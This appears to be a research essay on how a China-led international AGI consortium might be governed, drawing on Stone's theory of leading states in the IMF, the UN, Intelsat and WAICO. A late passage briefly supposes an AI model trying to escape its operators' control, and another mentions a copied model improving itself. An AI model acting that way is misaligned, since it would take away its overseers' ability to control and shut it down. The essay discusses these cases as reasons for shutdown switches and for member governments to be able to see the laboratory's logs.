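Other governments also pressure their own nationals, and the United States did so on a large scale in the 1950s. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury questioned American employees of the UN about communist ties. Some refused to answer, as the US Constitution allows, and the Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, dismissed them. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or applied to. Washington sent the findings to the Secretary-General, who formally decided whether to employ them. The FBI had an office at UN headquarters until Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, removed it.

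Twenty-one of the dismissed employees appealed to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which ruled for 11 of them in August 1953. The United States opposed paying them compensation, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly had no right to refuse. The episode fits Stone's theory well, because the United States got what it wanted from an executive who had discretion but lost before judges.

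It also weakens the claim that only China pressures its nationals. But the American programme mainly decided who could work for the UN, while the party's authority continues throughout an official's career. American courts could also restrain the programme, though slowly, whereas Chinese courts are unlikely to restrain the party. In 1984 a US federal appeals court ruled that the loyalty check violated the free speech rights of a doctor who wanted to work for WHO.

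### What would count against each view

The outside-options view would be hard to defend if China overrode decisions just as often in organisations it can't easily leave as in those it can replace. Taiwan's exclusion from WHO and ICAO looks like such a case, since China has no good alternative to either. But most members also recognise Beijing, so China may not need an override there. A better test would be a dispute in which most members opposed China and it had no good alternative to the organisation. If China still got its way through the executive head, outside options couldn't explain the result.

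Cases in which China succeeds without its own nationals or a veto count against a strong version of the personnel view. The World Bank's managers altered the Doing Business data to please China, although none of the main people involved was a Chinese national, and ICAO kept excluding Taiwan after Liu left. A Chinese official who openly defied Beijing on a vital matter and suffered no penalty would also count against it.

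The legitimacy view fails if China overrides the shared wishes of developing countries on a minor issue and persists after they complain publicly. Overriding them to protect a vital interest would be weaker evidence against the view, because even a restrained state may do so when enough is at stake. In 2016, for example, China rejected an international tribunal's ruling in favour of the Philippines over the South China Sea. The rejection showed the limits of China's restraint towards a developing country, but few other developing countries pressed it to comply, so it never had to choose between its claims and their goodwill.

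## What the theory predicts for an AGI consortium led by China

No government has founded an AGI consortium, an organisation through which several states would jointly build or control artificial general intelligence. In the best-known designs, either the United States is in charge or no single country is. Any prediction about a consortium led by China is therefore an inference from how leading states have behaved in quite different organisations, such as banks and UN agencies.

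### Designs for a consortium

The most restrictive design is a joint laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed this in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power and make cloud companies enforce the ban. The laboratory would work in secrecy on neutral ground, perhaps in Singapore. All members would share the benefits, but few would take part in the most advanced research. Hausenloy and his co-authors deliberately did not address whether governments would ever agree to this.

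A looser design is modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where states pool money for equipment that none of them would buy alone. It needn't ban AI work elsewhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a July 2024 news report that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had signaled support for a €100 billion "CERN for AI".

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers a structure closer to a company. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the example of Intelsat, the organisation that owned the first global network of communications satellites. From 1964, Intelsat's members invested capital, voted roughly in proportion to their use of the network and earned a return. COMSAT, a private company set up by the US government, managed the system.

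Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member could shut the centres down. Each founder would hold only part of the encrypted weights. China could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as one.

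WAICO has no laboratory or computing centre. At its launch in July 2026, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global. Veronika Blablová describes WAICO as mostly a container for activities that China already ran with individual countries, in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Slovak think tank CEIAS.

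WAICO could still grow into something larger. Magliveras notes that its Council may create subsidiary bodies and that the organisation may earn revenue from cooperative projects, so members could set up a shared computing centre without a new treaty. There is some demand for one. At the launch conference, Cambodia's prime minister called for wider access to advanced models and computing power.

### What China says it wants

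China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. At a conference a year later, Xi presented WAICO as an answer to developing countries' wish for a fairer share of the technology. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the UN Secretary-General told the conference that a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI, which is close to China's argument.

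China also says that AI must stay under human control. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) interprets this as opposing AI systems that train themselves beyond human control, and adds that "human control" in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. A consortium led by China might therefore be cautious about autonomous systems while giving the party a large say in how to restrain them.

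*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that Beijing is moving from exporting equipment to rewriting the norms and institutions of AI governance. Basu expects China to use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. He also expects China to keep control over the technology it shares. For example, a Chinese language model might censor material on the right to protest wherever it is used. In his view, China is doing what any leading power does, as the United States did with the internet.

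Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions. Two months later, 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement, so that part of his analysis is out of date. His broader point, that developing countries will take Chinese technology and training without adopting Chinese norms, may well still be right, because joining WAICO commits a government to very little.

Speeches are weak evidence about a consortium led by China, because they require no sacrifice and China has never had to choose between sharing a powerful model and keeping it. The closest it has come is in talks reported by the Financial Times and relayed by Chatham House, in which Chinese agencies discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the weights of their models. If Beijing restricted downloads, which so far it has only reportedly discussed,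 that would suggest China will share its models only until they become too valuable to give away.

### China's outside option

China's outside option is what it could build alone, and its models are good but usually several months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a similar estimate from US government testers in April 2026.

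Some evidence suggests a smaller gap. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat the best public American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest leading models at hacking tasks, which matter more to governments. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent in October. This is consistent with a gap of several months, because a few points on a test can take a long time to gain. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months.

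The shortage of chips is more serious. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China still relied on an American supplier in 2025, when Nvidia had 55 percent of the Chinese market for AI accelerators and domestic firms had nearly 41 percent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei won't close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that its output in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, even if it smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China makes at home.

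Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese laboratories against three American leaders, so the failure of one company would not end China's effort. But Chinese developers may not be able to fund that effort indefinitely. The economist Alicia García Herrero, writing in the CEIAS collection, argues that releasing model weights for free and competing fiercely leave them with almost no visible profit.

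So China can continue alone but may not reach AGI first. In Stone's theory, a state in that position should accept more limits on its conduct than one that hardly needs partners, as long as the partners bring something it lacks. Most WAICO members can offer markets and diplomatic support but few of the advanced chips China needs, so China would have little reason to accept strict limits in return. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the chip supply chain, could demand much stricter limits, but Forethought wants all three as founders of the American project.

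### What members would lose by leaving

At present, a country that fell out with China over AI would lose little. Epoch AI finds that the best models with downloadable weights have been about four months behind the best closed models in 2026, and nobody has to join an organisation to download the weights.

A consortium could make it harder for members to leave. The MAGIC proposal would make it illegal to build advanced AI outside the organisation, and Forethought's proposal would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that kept training frontier models. Restrictions on downloads would also leave departing members with fewer alternatives.

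The hypothetical organisation described earlier shows what follows. Its members averaged 3 − 13p, where p is the share of decisions that are crises, and they left once p passed 2/13, or about 15 percent, because they could get 1 outside. Now suppose that AGI makes leaving much worse and the outside value falls to −2. Members stay as long as

3 − 13p ≥ −2, or p ≤ 5/13,

which is about 38 percent of decisions.

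| Decisions that are crises | Members' average result | If leaving is worth 1 | If leaving is worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.7 | Stay | Stay |
| 20 percent | 0.4 | Leave | Stay |
| 30 percent | −0.9 | Leave | Stay |
| 40 percent | −2.2 | Leave | Leave |

The leading state could therefore override more than twice as many decisions before anyone left. At 30 percent, members would be worse off than if the consortium had never existed and they had kept their old alternative, worth 1. They would stay because being outside an existing consortium would be even worse. Stone's definition equates legitimacy with voluntary participation, so the consortium would count as legitimate.

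Members would also lose their protection in ordinary decisions. In the original example, where 10 percent of decisions were crises, members left if the leading state's meddling cut their result in ordinary decisions from 3 to below about 2.2. With an outside value of −2, they would stay until that result fell below about −1.1, so they would accept ordinary decisions that harmed them.

In the same example, future members may have a remedy. If three decisions in ten are crises, the leading state averages 6.7 − 0.3c, where c is its loss from each override. It could get 2 alone, so it would still join if c were as high as 15.7, compared with 9 when only one decision in ten was a crisis. Future members could therefore demand much stricter safeguards, but they would have to do so before the consortium existed, while they could still get 1 by refusing to join. Even then, a government that held out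 might find that the others had signed without it.

These numbers are invented, and a different assumption can cancel the effect. If members lost 30 instead of 10 from an override in a crisis, they would leave when p passed 5/33, which is again about 15 percent. An AGI consortium would probably involve both worse alternatives, which make members more tolerant, and worse overrides, which make them less tolerant, and nobody knows which would matter more.

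Intelsat is some evidence that poor alternatives weaken members. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, realised they lacked the technology, and settled for the best deal they could get. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. It gave its allies a say by requiring another 12.5 percent of the votes for 14 kinds of important decision. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent. Poor alternatives thus left the Europeans with less formal power as well, which one would not expect from Stone's usual exchange of votes for overrides.

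### Secrecy and discretion

Few of a development bank's loans are vital to its leading state. An AGI consortium, however, would have to decide who could use its strongest model, whether armed forces could, what the model would say about Taiwan or Xinjiang, and whether to pause training after a dangerous result. Beijing could have intense interests in any of these decisions. Whether Taiwan could join would also be contentious. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance in chipmaking, to improve the chance that China would join.

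Member governments couldn't vote on every security alert or request for access, so the executive would have wide discretion over several things:

- **Access.** If members used the model through an online service, the executive could slow it, limit it or cut it off for a particular country within minutes.
- **Weights.** Someone has to decide where the copies are, who holds the keys and when to replace them.
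- **Security.** Staff who run background checks could keep a member's engineers off a project and give secrecy as the reason.

Good security would make this worse. In MAGIC, researchers would work in separate compartments, and the laboratory would vet its findings before sharing them even with member states. These precautions against theft are sensible, but they would also keep most members from knowing what the staff were doing, much as confidential briefs did at the IMF. A leading state with its own people in the right compartments would know far more than the rest.

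Secrecy would also remove most of the penalty for an override, since in Stone's account that penalty is usually bad publicity. In the example, the leading state overrides ordinary decisions whenever the penalty falls below 2. An organisation that hides its work, and whose members would lose a great deal by leaving, would remove both of the restraints that Stone's theory relies on. The same would apply to an American consortium.

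### Where the three views of China disagree

The outside-options view holds that China will behave as the United States did once it has comparable alternatives, which suggests a consortium like the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The personnel view holds that China relies on its own nationals in key positions. It suggests a consortium like the World AI Cooperation Organization, in which members have equal votes and China exercises control as host. The legitimacy view holds that China needs the goodwill of developing countries, which suggests it would show restraint.

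| Feature | Outside-options view | Personnel view | Legitimacy view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Weighted, with a blocking share for China | Equal votes are acceptable | Equal votes and no Chinese veto |
| Seat | China, though some sites could be abroad | China, including the main data centres | A neutral city or several regions |
| Director | Anyone who takes Beijing's calls | A Chinese national | Rotates among members |
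| Seconded engineers | From any member with the skills | Chinese staff in training and security | Members' staff in every team |
| Emergency control | Rare overrides through the director | Chinese staff hold the keys | Members share the keys |

China's choice of voting arrangement would depend heavily on its partners. If major decisions needed three-quarters of the votes, as in the AIIB, China could block them with just over 25 percent. If they needed two-thirds, as in Forethought's draft, it would need just over a third. It would probably care most about blocking irreversible decisions, such as releasing a model's weights. Large partners could refuse to give China a larger share than their own, as India did when it pressed for equal shares in the New Development Bank.

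Giving every member an equal vote would reduce China's control less than it seems to. If two-thirds of the members voted to send the model weights to every capital, engineers in Shanghai would still have to send them, from a building that Chinese police could enter. Hosting the servers would give China physical control of the organisation's main asset, which is a stronger position than the influence over drafts and appointments that comes from hosting a training forum.

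Judging by its record, the safest prediction is that China would host the consortium's headquarters. It accepted a different voting rule in each of the AIIB, the New Development Bank and WAICO, and a rotating presidency in one of them, but all three have their headquarters in China. It could offer regional offices as a concession. Kazakhstan's president has already volunteered to host one for WAICO, though an office without servers would give Kazakhstan very little power.

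The director's nationality is harder to predict. A Chinese director would reassure Beijing but alarm other governments, and the surveys in France and Brazil suggest that the consortium's reputation would suffer. A foreign director might serve Beijing just as well if Chinese deputies ran security and training.

Other members would want to second engineers to the training teams, partly to learn how to build such systems themselves. China would worry that these engineers were helping their own intelligence services, and other members would worry about Chinese engineers for the same reason, since China's National Intelligence Law obliges them to help the security services. A likely compromise would put foreign engineers in safety testing and in applications such as medicine, and leave Chinese staff to train the models. If China insisted on this after developing countries had openly asked for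 more access, that would be evidence against the legitimacy view.

Emergency control is the best test of the three views, because a concession there would be a major sacrifice and hard to fake. Other governments could ask China to put half of the computing power abroad, split the encrypted weights among members and let foreign leaders shut down data centres on Chinese soil. The personnel view predicts that China would refuse. The legitimacy view predicts that it would agree if enough developing countries insisted. The outside-options view predicts that China would be more willing while it was behind the United States and needed partners, and less willing once it was ahead.

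### Where the comparison with lending fails

Nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied, whereas the IMF pays out its loans in instalments and can punish a borrower by withholding the next one. A member that obtained a copy of the weights could leave with much of what it had joined for, which gives China a strong reason to offer access through an online service and never hand over the weights. If China kept a full copy, the other members couldn't take it back after a quarrel. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a multilateral project would struggle to stop the technology from spreading at all.

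The contrast is weaker if models go out of date quickly. A government that left with a copy would still need chips, electricity and skilled staff to improve it, and might be well behind within a year. Future versions would then work much like future instalments. This argument fails if a copied model can do AI research well enough to improve itself.

A safety emergency also doesn't fit Stone's idea of an override, in which the leading state gains at the others' expense. If a model were trying to escape its operators' control, every member would want someone to shut it down at once, whatever the voting rules were. But other governments might not be able to tell a real emergency from an excuse to cut off their access, since the evidence would be inside a secret laboratory. They would need their own engineers there, with authority to see the logs.

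The most serious problem is that a lasting technical lead could end the bargain. In Stone's theory, the leading state restrains itself because it will want the others' cooperation again. In the original example, if an override carries a penalty of 5 and crises make up one decision in ten, the leading state averages 2.4 per decision inside the organisation and 2 outside, so membership is worth 0.4 per decision, or 40 over the next hundred. A state that could gain more than 40 by seizing the consortium's system would do better to seize it and lose the other members, whereas no single IMF loan was ever worth that much to the United States.

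Forethought proposes split weights and shutdown switches to prevent a member from defecting, and the member it suspects might do so is the United States. It leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments once one of them had a decisive advantage. The switches would work only if the host government hadn't secretly disabled them or copied the weights beforehand.

A lasting lead may never come about. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists as one possible outcome of AGI that progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. The leading state would then need its partners again, and Stone's reasoning would still apply. It also applies under the current gap, because China could hardly count on permanent dominance while American models are several months ahead. The theory is therefore more reliable for a Chinese consortium that is trying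 to catch up than for one that has pulled far ahead, although the other members would most need to know how China would behave in the second case.
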